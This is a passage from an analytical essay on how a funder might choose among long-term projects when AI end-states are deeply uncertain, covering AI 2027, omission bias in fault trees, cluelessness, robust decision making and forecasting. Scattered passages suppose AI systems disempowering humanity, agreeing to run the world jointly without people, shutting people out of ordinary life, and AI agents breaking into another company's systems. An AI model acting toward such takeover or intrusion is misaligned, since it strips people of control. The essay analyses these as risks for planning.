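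But everyone in the chip industry wanted Moore's Law to hold, whereas people dread many AI end-states, and dread can make an outcome more or less likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He also thinks people may organise against a future they fear. He criticises two well-known scenarios of humanity gradually losing control to AI for including only the feedback that makes matters worse, and for imagining that societies would slide towards catastrophe without much resistance. He suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could cause a sharp break in society before any superintelligence exists.

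In *AI 2027*, the obvious test case, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own research, with one ending in which developers race ahead and another in which they slow down. The team said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending what they described. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards better futures, so they wanted readers to react.

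Readers did react to the scenario. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Some people were pleased that he hadn't dismissed the idea of slowing down, while others worried that the story would encourage a race with China. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was annoyed when the scenario's co-creator later pushed back his dates. Marcus, a longstanding critic, complained that "we have been building our world around a fantasy".

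That complaint needs some qualification. Kokotajlo and colleagues had given 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, with median forecasts somewhat later. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article based on the Guardian's reporting, says their update around the start of 2026 moved fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. Kokotajlo explained that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, which doesn't mean that readers had slowed it down. In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50% chance that AI would take over the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

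It is also hard to trace any policy to *AI 2027*. American officials had already been thinking for years in terms of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes much of this thinking to a 2021 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer says the report influenced later policy and the choice of people who carried it out. That is better evidence of reflexivity than a vice president having read a scenario, although official commissions are meant to influence policy.

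*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues more generally that popular stories about AI narrow the range of policies that governments consider. It compares three manifesto-like texts from MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on AI's present harms. A close reading of these texts can show which policies each would rule out, but not whether any government ruled them out because of it. The paper also cites an analysis of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that national stories about AI can become hard to abandon because governments that have invested money and made promises then need to deliver something.

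Warnings can have little effect even when many people hear them. By mid-September 2026, AI agents had broken into another company's systems and more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for a slowdown. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz) found almost no substantive response from the American government. President Trump said he was not concerned about AI causing extinction and was worried about failing to "win AI".

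The group behind *AI 2027* now openly tries to change the outcome. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a co-author of the first scenario, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin. In tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian article that draws on the Washington Post, Kokotajlo predicts that an American president will one day panic about AI, and hopes that ideas like Plan A will be part of public debate by then. Because the plan is meant to make such a delay more likely, a planner shouldn't treat the probability of delay as independent of the plan.

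For the funder in the running example, publishing a scenario is therefore another act to evaluate. If the funder would publish the same scenarios whichever project it chose, any change in the odds applies to all three projects. That change can affect their ranking only by making the worlds they suit more or less likely, and W(s) again drops out of the comparison. If the charter team alone would publish a vivid story about a singleton, the charter's score should include the story's effect.

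### Can a small funder ignore its effect on the odds?

A small funder might reply that one grant can't change who governs the world, so it may as well treat the odds as fixed. That sounds modest, and two percentage points is a lot to expect from one institute.

But a small grant also does little good directly. Suppose the funder can afford only a tenth of each project, and that a tenth of the money has a tenth of every effect. The institute then shifts 0.2 points of probability, and its value falls from 0.54 to about 0.46. The reserve is worth 0.49, so the funder should still switch to it. A grant's small size is a reason to ignore its effect on the odds only if that effect shrinks faster than the direct benefit, as it might if, for example, nobody listens to an institute below a certain size.

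The stakes matter as much as the size of the shift. Forty ordinary grants is a very small difference between two ways of governing the whole world for fifty years or more. If the funder thinks the difference is a million grants, the institute loses its lead over the reserve by reducing the probability of a singleton by just one in two million. No forecaster could detect a change that small, so unchanged forecasts don't justify ignoring it.

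*AI 2027* reached a vice president, which suggests that small organisations can sometimes get the attention of very powerful people. Most essays about the future of AI don't have that reach, so a funder who reasons from this one will overestimate what the next can do.

A better defence for the small funder is that it may not know which outcome its grant makes more likely. An institute that helps rivals bargain could keep a multipolar world going, or it could help them agree to merge into a singleton. Suppose the institute shifts the odds by one chance in 100,000, and the multipolar world is a million units worse than the singleton. The shift then gains or loses 10 units. If the funder thinks the institute is 51% likely to favour a multipolar world and 49% likely to favour a singleton, the expected loss is 0.2, and the institute still leads the reserve by 0.3 points. At 60% to 40%, the expected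 loss is 2 and the institute comes last.

A funder can therefore treat the odds as fixed if the likely shift, multiplied by the stakes and by how much more likely the funder thinks one direction is than the other, is much smaller than the gap between the projects. The reserve probably passes this test, since it is hard to see how a store of seeds would help anyone win or lose a contest for control of the world. The bargaining institute and the charter are both meant to influence how the world's rulers behave, so the funder has to work out how each would change the odds.

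## What does a small set of end-states leave out?

Even if the funder knew exactly how each project would change the odds, the table would still have only three columns: a singleton, a multipolar world and no transformation. An omitted detail matters only if it would make some projects do better or worse, and most would not. A singleton's official language, for example, is no reason to prefer one project to another.

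Dietrich, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, illustrates two kinds of omission with a planner who is deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner may never have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without distinguishing the directions it could come from, even though the best site depends on the direction. People who plan by end-states can make both mistakes. They can also forget that the world will keep changing after it reaches the state they described.

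### Futures missing from the list

People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out, even when the subject is familiar. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a branch for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Some saw a version with three of the named branches missing.

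If those students had noticed the gap, they would have moved the missing share into the catch-all. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report what they did instead, along with the results for professional mechanics:

| Who, and which branches were missing | Catch-all on the full diagram | Catch-all on the cut diagram | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students**: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
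| **Students**: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| **Mechanics**: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a further study, people who saw a diagram with branches missing also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

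Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average, almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into the catch-all, while students with the same diagram moved only 16%. However, only 29 mechanics took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

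Suppose the funder has overlooked a future, with a 20% chance, in which AI systems run the world jointly under agreements that leave people out. The bargaining institute's research helped them reach those agreements, so it is worth −10. The charter is meant for a single governing system, so it is worth 0. The reserve is worth 3, because people would have some use for seeds and knowledge of their own. The three original scenarios keep their relative odds but now share the remaining 80%:

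- A: 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2.3
- B: 0.8 × 4.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.8
- C: 0.8 × 4.9 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.5

The reserve is now clearly the better choice, and it would still be better if the overlooked future had only a 4% chance. A funder who had guessed 3% would stay with the institute. But if that guess were too low by the same factor as the mechanics' or the students' guesses, the right figure would be between 6% and 10%, and the funder would do better with the reserve. The comparison is loose, because the missing branches accounted for more than a third of starting failures, while nobody knows what share of possible futures a list of end-states misses.

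The funder gave the institute 10 in the multipolar column while picturing powers that people control. Someone could argue that a world run jointly by several AI systems is also multipolar, so the funder hadn't overlooked it, but then the column is wrong because the 10 assumed human control.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that ambiguous categories like this make the problem worse, because it isn't clear where a missing cause belongs. More generally, people couldn't easily think of the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow also tested whether people trusted the diagram to list everything important, and this explained none of the error. The students' instructions had already told them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. So warning readers that a set of scenarios is incomplete, as Aaronson and Barak do, probably isn't enough.

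Futures that nobody has experienced are especially easy to miss. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, found that people living on flood plains rarely worried about losses larger than those from recent floods. He thought this was partly because they couldn't imagine floods that had never happened.

A planner can also overcorrect, because vivid dangers tend to seem more likely than they are. Slovic and colleagues say that leading recombinant DNA researchers (who work with DNA combined from different sources) soon regretted telling the public about remote risks from newly created organisms. The scariest stories got the publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

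### Different worlds under one label

Another mistake is to score a project in one vivid version of a scenario and use that score for the whole scenario. The funder may have given the charter 14 under a singleton while picturing a group of founders looking for a constitution. But a singleton could also be a dictatorship or a machine that takes no advice. If the charter is worth 14 in only 30% of singleton worlds and nothing in the others, its average under a singleton is 4.2, and its overall expected value falls from 4.7 to about 1.8.

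This doesn't change the funder's choice at the original odds, because the institute was already ahead. It does change the choice at the odds based on Metaculus's October 2024 forecast, which put a singleton at 40%. At those odds, the charter used to come first with 6.0. It now gets only about 2.1, and the reserve wins with 4.8.

The institute's score needs the same check. If the institute is worth 10 in fewer than 90% of multipolar worlds and nothing in the rest, the reserve overtakes it, assuming the reserve still averages 5. Reaching 90% would be hard, because the powers in some of those worlds may never negotiate.

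A typical case can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the charter is worth 14 in nearly all singleton worlds but 1,000 in 1% of them, where its clauses become permanent law. Its average value in singleton worlds is then about 24, which gives it the highest expected value, 7.7. A funder who considers only the typical case would miss this. But anyone who wants to fund the charter can imagine such a rare outcome, so the 1% figure needs some justification beyond the story.

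Under minimax regret, the choice can also depend on whether the funder averages these worlds or lists them separately, even if the funder's beliefs stay the same. The charter is worth 14 in 30% of singleton worlds, which gives an average of 4.2. If the funder enters that average, the largest regrets are 4.2 for the institute, 9 for the charter and 5 for the reserve, so the funder picks the institute. If the funder splits the singleton column into worlds that use the charter and worlds that don't, the largest regrets are 14, 9 and 10, so the funder picks the charter.

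Planners could ask experts for a range instead of a typical value, but experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did. Experts asked about charters under a singleton would have even less to go on than these engineers, who had data on other embankments, because there is no data from other singletons.

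Some of the variation depends on what the planner values. Aaronson and Barak separate Singularia from Paperclipalypse by how AIs treat people. A reader, Isaac Grosof, commented on their post that he cares more about whether beings of any kind lead interesting and joyful lives. He would count a world where flourishing AIs have replaced humanity as a good outcome. A planner who agrees with him would have to divide Paperclipalypse before scoring anything against it, because the label covers worlds full of happy minds as well as worlds with none.

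### After the end-state arrives

End-states may not be final. Aaronson and Barak accept that one of their worlds could turn into another, and their policy advice depends on this. In Futurama, where AI is a powerful tool that mostly does good, they would use antitrust and open-science rules to keep power from concentrating, because otherwise the world could become AI-Dystopia. A planner who treats Futurama as settled would see little reason for those rules.

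The funder's table describes the world fifty years from now, and a world that is multipolar then could still become a singleton later. At the invented rate of 10% per decade, about 41% of multipolar worlds would do so in the following fifty years. If the charter is worth 14 in those worlds and 1 in the others, its average in the multipolar column rises from 1 to about 6.3, and its expected value rises to 7.4, well ahead of the institute even if the institute keeps its full 5.4. But the charter would have to last a century. If it had a one in three chance of lasting through the second fifty years, the two projects would be almost tied.

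A project also has to survive the transition to be useful. The institute is worth 10 in a multipolar world only if it still exists when the rival powers need it. Suppose it has a 1% chance each year of closing, because its donors lose interest or a government shuts it down. It then has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, and its expected value falls to 3.3. Even with a yearly risk of 0.2%, its expected value would fall below the reserve's if the reserve were certain to last. A real seed store could also burn down or lose its funding, so planners need to know which project is more fragile, and they can't learn that from the names of the end-states.

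The route to an end-state can also determine what a project is worth there. If a singleton forms by treaty, there will probably have been years of negotiations in which somebody could propose the charter, but if it forms by surprise attack, there may have been no negotiations at all. The funder should score the charter very differently in these two worlds, even though both belong in the same column.

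Jedlička argues that social reactions, such as organised resistance, can make the path of AI branch, reverse or jump. Different countries may also adopt AI at different speeds. If he is right, the world of 2076 may not have a single end-state. One region could have an AI-run government while another has banned the systems such a government needs. He acknowledges that his historical examples are mainly analogies, so they give a planner reason to expect surprises but little idea which ones.

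### Small worlds and large ones

Every table leaves things out, so the funder needs to know when a short one gives the same choice as a complete one. Suppose that each scenario s is really a large group of fully described worlds, and call one of those worlds w. The short table gives exactly the right expected values if the probabilities of the columns are right and every score is a proper average:

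V(a,s) = Σ P(w|s) × V(a,w)

Each world w counts in proportion to how likely it is if s comes about. This again assumes that the project doesn't change those probabilities. A table with three columns can then replace one with three billion, unless the funder is using minimax regret.

The scores don't have to be perfect either, since an error shared by every project in a column doesn't affect how they compare. The private force of arms inspectors trails the institute by 2.4 points, so the funder could reject it even if the scores were quite rough. The institute leads the reserve by only 0.5, and any of the omissions described so far could reverse their order.

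The funder can't confirm that a score is a proper average without knowing the worlds it averages over, and the table was kept short because nobody could list them. Savage's theory supports the use of expected value, but *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that he thought the theory was valid only in what he called a small world. He described a small world as one in which it is always feasible to "look before you leap", and a large world as one in which there are some bridges people can't cross until they come to them.

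*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts designing a can with designing an aircraft's flight controls. A manufacturer can safely claim that no other can design uses less tin, but a flight-control designer can't make a similar claim because the conditions the aircraft will fly in are too complex and uncertain. The funder made up the scenarios, and the future may not fit any of them, even though a complete table of projects, scenarios and values makes the funder's problem look like the can manufacturer's.

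### Can anyone weigh futures that nobody has thought of?

Some philosophers think the difficulty is more fundamental than rough averages. Any action has consequences that nobody can predict, and over a long enough period these may far outweigh the ones people planned for. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves distinguishes simple sources of this problem from complex ones.

In simple cases, we have no reason to expect the unpredictable effects to favour one choice over another. If the institute hires a researcher, the change in her commute may alter which strangers meet, and so who is born over the next few centuries. Some of those people might do great harm, but so might the people born if the funder spends the money on seeds instead. Greaves thinks the funder can treat these possibilities as cancelling out.

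In complex cases, we have reasons to expect better unpredictable effects from each choice than from the other, and no clear way to weigh those reasons. The institute might prevent a war between AI-run powers, or it might help AI systems combine against people, and it isn't obvious that these possibilities cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

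Greaves has since favoured choosing actions mainly for their expected effects on the distant future, which would lead an altruist towards projects like the funder's. In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that this doesn't escape the problem, because planners are unaware of many possible futures and have only coarse descriptions of the rest, much like Dietrich's planner with the tsunami. Under ordinary uncertainty, he says, people know which outcomes they are trading off, but not which will happen. He thinks someone trying to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at any time, doesn't know which outcomes they are trading off.

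DiGiovanni gives the example of someone funding research to stop AI systems from disempowering humanity. The research might speed up AI development, make AI companies complacent, or draw people away from more useful work. It could also affect an arms race that ends in war. Even success is hard to value without knowing how people would use the future and how the AIs would have used it. DiGiovanni thinks that if the project looks good under some reasonable assumptions about these details and bad under others, and any choice among them is arbitrary, the funder has no grounds for calling it better or worse than doing nothing.

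His strongest evidence is that one missing idea can reverse a conclusion. Someone who had never heard of the alignment problem might want to build superintelligence as fast as possible to prevent other disasters. But the example can also support the opposite view, because people did think of the alignment problem, and those who learned of it could change their plans.

A common reply is to add a catch-all scenario, as the fault-tree researchers did. The funder would then have to estimate its probability, which the experiments suggest will be too low, and score each project in a future that nobody has described. The catch-all affects the choice only if some projects seem better suited to surprises. The funder may have grounds for thinking so, since a bargaining institute is useful only if some parties want to bargain, whereas stored seeds are useful as long as people need food. If the seed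 reserve scores 2 in the catch-all and the other projects score 0, the reserve overtakes the institute once the catch-all's probability passes 20%. DiGiovanni would presumably question the score of 2, which the funder can't justify very well.

Another reply is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose the funder can say only that the overlooked future, where the institute is worth −10, has a chance between 0% and 20%. At 0% the institute beats the reserve by 0.5, and at 20% it loses by 2.2, so the funder can't use the range to choose between them. But the reserve beats the charter at every probability in the range, so the funder can drop the charter. Imprecise probabilities can therefore give some guidance. But DiGiovanni, who also uses them, thinks honest ranges for the impartial good are so wide that almost no project would beat another at every probability.

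*A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) is an attempt to keep more of Savage's approach in large worlds by still assigning a number to each event. That would let the funder decide, but a formal rule can't supply information about futures nobody has described.

The most direct reply is that every decision uses a coarse model. People change jobs and take aspirin without listing every possible consequence. DiGiovanni accepts this but says such decisions have local goals in familiar settings and mostly don't depend on what people have failed to imagine. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, a reply to his argument, asks how coarse a description must be before someone should suspend judgement rather than trust a best guess. It also rejects the most radical version of the claim, that nobody could ever have grounds to prefer one action over another for the sake of the impartial good.

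The missing line is a weakness in DiGiovanni's argument, but it doesn't justify the funder's table, because some cases fall clearly on one side of a line even when it is hard to locate. Everyday coarse models are also better tested than the table. Someone who takes a job for bad reasons usually finds out within a year or two and can leave, and after many such decisions people learn roughly which details they can ignore. The funder has to wait fifty years to find out whether three columns were enough, and has only one attempt.

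How much this matters depends on what the funder wants. If it wants to help people recover from a famine in the next few decades, we know fairly well from past famines what a seed reserve can do, and the unknown details probably won't reverse the conclusion. If it wants the best possible future for every being that will ever exist, the institute's 0.5-point lead over the reserve is almost no reason to choose it. Justifying that comparison would take much better evidence than the table contains, even if DiGiovanni is wrong that no such comparison can be justified.

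## What can be done instead of conditioning on a few end-states?

A planner can start from a project instead of a list of end-states, and ask what would make the project fail. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) develops this idea into a method called robust decision making. The method is meant for deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know or can't agree on how the main forces interact, how likely different developments are, or how good the outcomes would be.

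The planner first writes down the actions available now, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect them. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one strategy with one guess about how the world works. The planner looks for futures in which a strategy does badly compared with the alternatives, revises the strategy, and tests it again. People propose the strategies and the computer searches for counterexamples because people are good at inventing plans but tend to overlook inconvenient facts.

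Lempert and colleagues tried this on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. They began with fixed strategies, from staying on the present course to a crash effort, and found none that was robust. They then tested strategies that set a milestone and adjust along the way, and settled on one they called Safety Valve. A safety valve makes sure that emissions fall but stops the cuts from getting too expensive (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, *Shaping the Future*, 2005). They also searched for the futures where Safety Valve did worst.

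### Scenarios that come out of the analysis

Nobody can read a million cases, so planners need a way to summarise the failures. Bryant and Lempert described one in 2010, called "scenario discovery". An algorithm looks for a short description, using only a few of the uncertainties, that fits most of the cases where the plan fails and few of the cases where it succeeds. That description is the scenario, and the planner gets it at the end of the analysis, whereas someone who plans by end-states has to choose the scenarios before testing anything.

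The funder in the running example can do a small version by hand. Suppose it is unsure of two numbers behind the bargaining institute's score. One is the chance of a singleton, which could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, while the chance of "no transformation" stays at 20%. The other is how often rival powers negotiate. The institute is worth 10 in multipolar worlds where they do and nothing in those where they don't. The table gives the institute's expected value for 25 combinations of the two numbers.

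| Chance of a singleton | Powers negotiate in 20% of multipolar worlds | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| **20%** | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| **30%** | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| **40%** | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| **50%** | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

If the funder counts anything below 3 as a failure, the institute fails in 12 of the 25 cases. Nine of those 12 failures are among the ten cases that fit the description "powers negotiate in 40% of multipolar worlds or fewer." This funder therefore most needs to think about the scenario "the rivals seldom talk," which wasn't one of the original three columns.

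The funder can now revise the plan. Suppose the institute spends part of its budget on getting rivals to negotiate, so that it is worth 8 where they would have negotiated anyway and 4 where they wouldn't have. The number of failures drops from 12 to 9. In eight of those nine, the probability of a singleton is 40% or more, so the next revision should deal with singletons. But under the original assumptions, where the probability of a singleton is 30% and the powers always negotiate, the revision lowers the institute's expected value from 5.4 to 4.4.

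The reserve needs no revision, because its expected value stays between 4.7 and 5.1 in all 25 cases. A funder looking for a robust plan would choose it. If the original assumptions are right, its expected value is half a point lower than the institute's. That is a small loss, but robust plans are sometimes much worse than the best one. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) make this objection to robust policies in general in *Future Indices*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that the more likely one scenario becomes, the more a policy should target it and the less it should hedge against the rest.

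The 12 failures out of 25 don't amount to a 48% chance of failure, because the funder picked the ranges and the cells may not be equally likely. To decide whether the institute's weak spot matters, someone still has to judge how likely it is that rivals will rarely negotiate. Lempert and colleagues bring probability back at a similar point, when they compare Safety Valve's expected regret with that of its best alternative in the futures where it does worst. But the method gives the planner a narrower question to answer, and there may be some evidence about how often rivals negotiate.

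A more serious objection is that the model still limits which futures can appear. The charter fails in only five of these 25 cases, all with a singleton at 10%. It looks sturdier than the institute only because the table varies how often powers negotiate, which matters mainly to the institute, but not whether a singleton's founders would ever use a charter. Lempert and colleagues hope that a large ensemble will contain something close enough to whatever happens. But no number of runs will produce a future in which AI systems make agreements without people if the model has no variable for it.

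### What would it be worth to know?

Lempert and colleagues note that robust strategies often adapt as new information comes in. A funder could go further and wait until it is clearer which end-state is coming. We can use the running example to estimate what waiting is worth.

If the funder knew the end-state in advance, it would fund the charter under a singleton, the institute in a multipolar world, and the reserve if there is no transformation. The expected value would be 0.3 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.4. Without that knowledge, the best choice is the institute, with an expected value of 5.4. Knowing which scenario is coming is therefore worth at most 5 points, nearly as much as the institute itself.

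Real evidence is worth less because it can be wrong. Suppose the funder could get a signal of whether a singleton is coming, and it is right 80% of the time whether or not one is. If the funder backs the charter when the signal is positive and the institute when it is negative, the result is worth about 7.8, so the signal adds 2.4 points. A signal that is right only 60% of the time adds about 0.6.

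These figures assume that waiting doesn't reduce the projects' value. If a delay reduced every project's value by the same proportion, waiting would be worthwhile, even for perfect knowledge, only if the loss was below about 48%. The losses probably wouldn't be equal. Suppose that by the time a singleton is visible, it is too late for the charter but not for the other two projects. The funder would then have to use the reserve under a singleton, and knowing the end-state would be worth 2 points instead of 5. If the institute also has to start now because it needs decades to build trust, the only project left after waiting is the reserve, worth 4.9, which is less than the institute would have been worth if the funder had picked it at the start.

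This is a problem for adaptive plans when a project takes decades, because the projects that gain most from information may be unable to wait for it. A funder can sometimes avoid this by paying for a small first stage. If a tenth of the grant would keep all three projects ready to start, and value falls in proportion to the money left, perfect knowledge would still yield about 9.4 points. But it seems doubtful that a tenth of the money could sustain a charter or an institute for decades.

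### Plans with triggers

Governments can adapt more easily than the funder, since they can revise many policies every year. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare contingency plans for AGI arriving soon and decide in advance which developments should make them reassess. They suggest two triggers: AI systems completing multi-week software engineering projects without human help, and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean that the assumptions behind plans for long timelines need revising.

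They also base different decisions on different evidence. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before those systems are on sale. Labour policies can respond to measured changes in jobs and wages, but retraining and unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start on them before the damage appears. Support for research should continue whatever the timeline. Most of their remaining recommendations aim to improve the evidence, through independent evaluations of AI systems, outside checks on influential forecasting models, and monitoring by AI companies of how much of their own research they have automated.

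As of early October 2026, there is no clear evidence that AI has met either trigger. METR, which measures the length of task an AI system can complete half the time, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) calls results above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, so METR cannot yet reliably measure whether AI can complete a project of several weeks. OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, under human direction, its system does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

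Whether AI has met the research trigger depends on what counts as automating research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which cover only one company. If the share kept growing by 25 points every six months, it would pass 50% around February 2027. But Anthropic had already reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. Someone who treats coding as most of AI research could argue that the trigger has been met at Anthropic, while someone who cares about who directs the work could argue that it hasn't.

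Sarma and colleagues foresee this kind of argument and warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They note that AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to stay hard for years, yet none of these milestones alone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, and people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them.

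The warning is sensible, but following it removes much of the appeal of triggers. If crossing a threshold only starts a discussion, people committed to the old plan can argue that this crossing doesn't count. Fixed thresholds also go out of date. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below experts. By September its publisher, Epoch AI, had declared the hardest tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). A planner with a forty-year project would probably have to rewrite the triggers many times, and should at least decide who will measure each one before anybody has a reason to dispute the result.

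### Joining scenarios to short-term forecasts

Forecasters do best on precise questions about the near future, but planners need answers to vague questions about the distant future. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) proposes connecting the two with clusters of questions. Planners write long-term scenarios as usual, then look for short-term events that would be more likely on the way to one scenario than to another. Forecasters then estimate the probabilities of those events.

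Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. For the triumphant one, they would ask whether China will control a disputed island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster will have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. A government shouldn't change its strategy because of any single answer. But if forecasts on the whole cluster of questions start moving in the same direction, it could adjust before any of the events has happened.

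Planners who look for signposts without this discipline tend to see evidence for whichever scenario they have in mind. Precise questions make this harder. A precise question has to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" doesn't.

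Page and colleagues put a simplified version into practice at CSET. They wrote three scenarios for 2025, based on whether tension between the United States and China rose and whether the AI industry boomed. They then asked a crowd of people, mainly graduate students, to forecast measurable quantities. They scored each forecast by taking its difference from a projection of past trends and dividing that by the width of the projection's 95% confidence interval. For instance, the crowd expected US–China trade in 2021 to be $142 billion below the trend, and the interval was $156 billion wide, which gives a score of 0.9. Averaging this with the scores for visas, public opinion and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace gave 0.6 for rising tension.

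The results counted against the scenario in which tension fell and AI boomed, and left the other two close together. They also depended heavily on the choice of measures. Page and colleagues note that different weights would have raised the tension score from 0.6 to 0.8. The crowd also expected remote software jobs to exceed their trend by a score of 5.2, which favoured the scenario that the tension score counted against. If someone had averaged all the scores into one figure per scenario, the remote-jobs score, which came from the first year of the pandemic, could have outweighed the others. Page and colleagues sensibly declined to do that with so few measures.

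In the running example, suppose a question about one developer's lead has a 30% chance of resolving "yes" within three years if a singleton is coming and a 15% chance otherwise. A "yes" would raise the chance of a singleton from 30% to 46%, and the funder should switch to the charter. A "no" would lower it to 26%, and the funder should stay with the institute. If the funder loses nothing by waiting, the answer is worth about half a point.

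The 30% and the 15%, however, are guesses. The forecasters will eventually learn whether they were right about the developer's lead, but they won't learn for decades, if ever, whether such a lead makes a singleton more likely. Scoblic and Tetlock acknowledge that even the best forecasters do little better than chance when predicting three to five years ahead. Clusters are meant to work within that limit, but to do so they rely on somebody's theory of how short-term events lead to the end-state.

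### Which questions would change people's minds?

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out which short-term questions matter most. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change that probability and said by how much. Their answers form a tree of conditional probabilities, with extinction at the end. The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions.

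They then rated each question by its value of information. Here that means how much an answer would change someone's *beliefs*, whereas the funder's example measured how much it would improve a decision. A question scores well if the event is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot, so a question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen scores badly.

Eight superforecasters compared a selection of the new questions with popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The best question resolving by 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's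 population for over a year. If that happened, the superforecasters would raise their estimates of the probability of extinction about thirteenfold and the experts theirs about twofold. The superforecasters' estimates had more room to multiply because they started at an average of 0.25%, compared with about 17% for the experts.

These forecasters evidently consider the popular questions a poor guide to what matters, but the new ones wouldn't resolve much either. The top question overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the world responding ineffectually, would on average remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty, compared with less than 0.3% for the best of the popular questions.

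Learning of an AI arms race with a multipolar result would not have changed the superforecasters' estimates of extinction, and would have raised the experts' by about a tenth. These forecasters didn't see the number of competing powers as an important clue to whether humanity survives. That number could still greatly affect how much a charter or a bargaining institute is worth, but nobody asked them about that.

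The samples were tiny, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the ratings. The experts were all worried about AI and the superforecasters were all sceptical, so the study can't separate forecasting skill from opinions about AI. The ratings also record only how people expect to change their minds, and the researchers can't check whether they do until the first questions resolve in 2030. The process takes a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions, though a shorter version might be enough for a funder who only needs to choose among three projects.

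### Writing one future out in full

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends more detailed scenarios instead of more scenarios. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone recommending a policy write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to say what happens next and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests. If no such story is possible, there is good reason to doubt the proposal.

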